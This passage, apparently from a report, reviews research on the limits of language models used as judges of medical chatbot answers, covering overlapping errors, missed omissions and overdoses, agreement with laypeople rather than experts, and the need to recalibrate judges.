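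Adding more judges helped little because their errors largely overlapped. On Ghafouri's main measure, the best single judge scored 0.81 and all six together scored about 0.85. Combining the judges with the rule-based program raised detection from 87% to 97%, because the program makes different mistakes.

Calling a model medical doesn't guarantee that it has expertise, either. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges had no special medical training and caught all nine. All six were fairly small models that anyone can download, and today's strongest models might do better. Also, no clinician had reviewed the fixed rules that set the severity levels.

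Models also have difficulty detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking a model to check medical notes. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the model scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, the figure was 50% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Asking the model to list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note worked better, but even the most sensitive version caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

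Models may also resemble laypeople more than experts, as the JUDGE-BENCH results suggested. In Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, GPT-4 chose between pairs of answers about diet and mental health. It agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both fields. It agreed with dietitians only 64% of the time and with psychologists 60%, while dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. GPT-4 is now very old, so the comparison is worth repeating with newer models. Szymanski and colleagues suggest using a model to eliminate the worst chatbots and experts to judge the rest. This saves expert time, but if the model eliminates a safe chatbot, the experts never see it and can't correct the mistake.

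The choice of judge can change a study's main result. Afrasyab tested an instruction that told chatbots to check whether they had enough evidence before answering. The measured reduction in unsafe overconfident answers was 24.7 percentage points with one AI judge and 13.1 points with a judge from another company.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, also warn that a judge and a chatbot from the same family of models may have the same gaps in their knowledge. Agreement statistics can't distinguish accurate judging from this "shared ignorance", as the review calls it. Of the 49 studies reviewed, 13 involved no human experts, and the others typically had about three. None of the 49 studies had tested whether a judge can tell minor errors from life-threatening ones, or whether its ratings stay stable over time.

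Stability matters because developers replace models often, and a new version may have different blind spots. The items being rated can also change. When Fox and colleagues moved from their test set to real notes from commercial products, none of their chosen cut-offs carried over. Li and colleagues propose recalibrating a judge every quarter if its errors could affect patients indirectly, and monitoring it continuously if they could affect patients directly. For the company's chatbot, that would mean repeating the test with planted harms after every update to the judge or the chatbot, with some new cases each time.
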